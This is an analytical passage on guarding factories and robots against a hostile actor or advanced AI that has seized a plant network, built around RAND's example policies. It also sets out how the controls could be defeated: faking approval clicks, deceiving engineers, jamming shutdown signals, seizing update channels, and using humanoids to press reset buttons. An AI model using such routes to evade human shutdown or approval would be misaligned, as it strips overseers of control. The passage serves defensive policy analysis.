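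A humanoid robot could also take the place of the person on the floor. If it can walk to the manual reset button outside the fence, it can press it, and it could also clear jams and fill racks. A switch that cannot be operated over the network would therefore not stop an attacker who controls a mobile robot in the same building. A padlock, or a key that the owner has taken home, would be a stronger safeguard.

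So far, humanoids in factories are mostly on trial, and one that fails to place one bracket in 25 would do maintenance poorly. Cotra and Lee disagree in part about how long this will last. Cotra thinks humanoids are limited mainly by their control software, so better AI could make existing machines much more useful. Lee stresses their weak hands, short battery life and frequent repairs, and adds that for most tasks a simpler robot is cheaper if a person sets the box of parts beside it. Unstaffed factories will stay rare for a long time if Lee is right, but if Cotra is right, the number of humanoids already in a building will be important to its security.

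### RAND's proposals in a factory

Vermeer and colleagues wrote their example policies for mobile robots, and they caution that anyone using them would have to consider practical difficulties and trade-offs. Several of the policies are also relevant to fixed robots.

One safeguard is to limit a robot's speed, range of motion and torque. For example, a gardening robot can be made to move slowly and a care robot can be given a weak grip. Another is to apply the cybersecurity principle of least functionality, under which a robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires. Ordinary factories may be far from this. In a case study by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, a cobot in Slovenia lifts parts of 2.5 to 3.5 kilograms, 600 to 700 times a day, but can carry up to 15 kilograms. An arm rated for half as much would probably do the job, even with a gripper attached. An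 attacker could use the spare capacity to handle parts more than four times as heavy.

A factory has good reason to buy a larger arm than its current job needs, because it may want to move the arm to a heavier job in a few years. A welding line has even less room for limits, because slower robots produce fewer frames. Physical limits are preferable to settings, because an attacker may be able to change the settings. Limiting the robots' size and speed would reduce the harm a retasked robot could do to people nearby, but would do little to prevent light work such as assembling electronics.

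Another policy would allow software updates only while the robot is at rest and connected by wire to an authorised charging station. For humanoids and transport vehicles, this would block updates by radio and prevent an attacker from changing a fleet's software in the middle of a shift. But a welding robot is always connected by wire, and in most plants that wire leads to the network an attacker would have seized. The nearest equivalent for fixed robots is to accept new software only from a computer at the cell, and only when a key is turned to the right position.

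Delivering software by cable does not make it trustworthy. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots. If an intruder took over the manufacturer's update service, every robot would receive the altered software over an authorised cable. A robot that follows plain-language instructions can be given different work without an update, so a rule about updates would not protect its daily orders.

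Vermeer and colleagues would also forbid advanced AI from building or loading robot controllers without direct human authorisation. On a seized plant network, on-screen approval would offer little protection, because the attacker could fake the click or show the engineer a false description of the program. Approval by turning a key at the cell is harder to fake, but an engineer could still be deceived into giving it.

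The last relevant policy would require robots to have a receiver for shutdown signals, so that the authorities or the owner could order a robot by radio to go to a safe place and stop. If the signal goes through the robot's main computer, an attacker who controls that computer can block it. A receiver that opens the battery circuit directly avoids this problem, but the robot then stops where it is instead of going to a safe place. A researcher writing in Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for a simpler arrangement, a physical emergency brake that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

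Designers would also have to decide what a robot does when it receives no signal. If it runs until it receives a stop message, an attacker can keep it running by jamming the radio signal. If it runs only while it receives a valid permission signal, jamming stops it. The second design suits a seized factory better, but it lets any saboteur with a transmitter halt production. It also makes the secret keys that authenticate the permission signal very valuable, since whoever holds them could keep every robot running or stop them all. A fixed robot can instead be kept off with a padlock on its main switch, which needs no radio or secret keys, as long as somebody can reach the switch.

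Most of RAND's policies govern how a robot moves and who can control it, but the suggested ban on fully autonomous production of hazardous materials concerns what a factory makes. It would deliberately keep people in the process, whereas the seat-frame line needs them only because its clamps must be changed by hand. Someone would have to load, check or release the material by hand, so an attacker could not run the plant without recruiting or deceiving that person. The ban would give up the labour savings of full automation, a loss that is small compared with the possible harm from explosives or toxic chemicals but hard to justify for seat frames.

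Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that governments and companies would have to agree that a ban is necessary, that some makers would ignore it or comply only with its wording, and that inspectors could not keep up with very large numbers of robots. The problem of numbers is smaller for factories than for household robots, because a plant that makes hazardous materials has an address and usually a licence. An inspector can visit and check whether a person really has to turn a key before the process continues.
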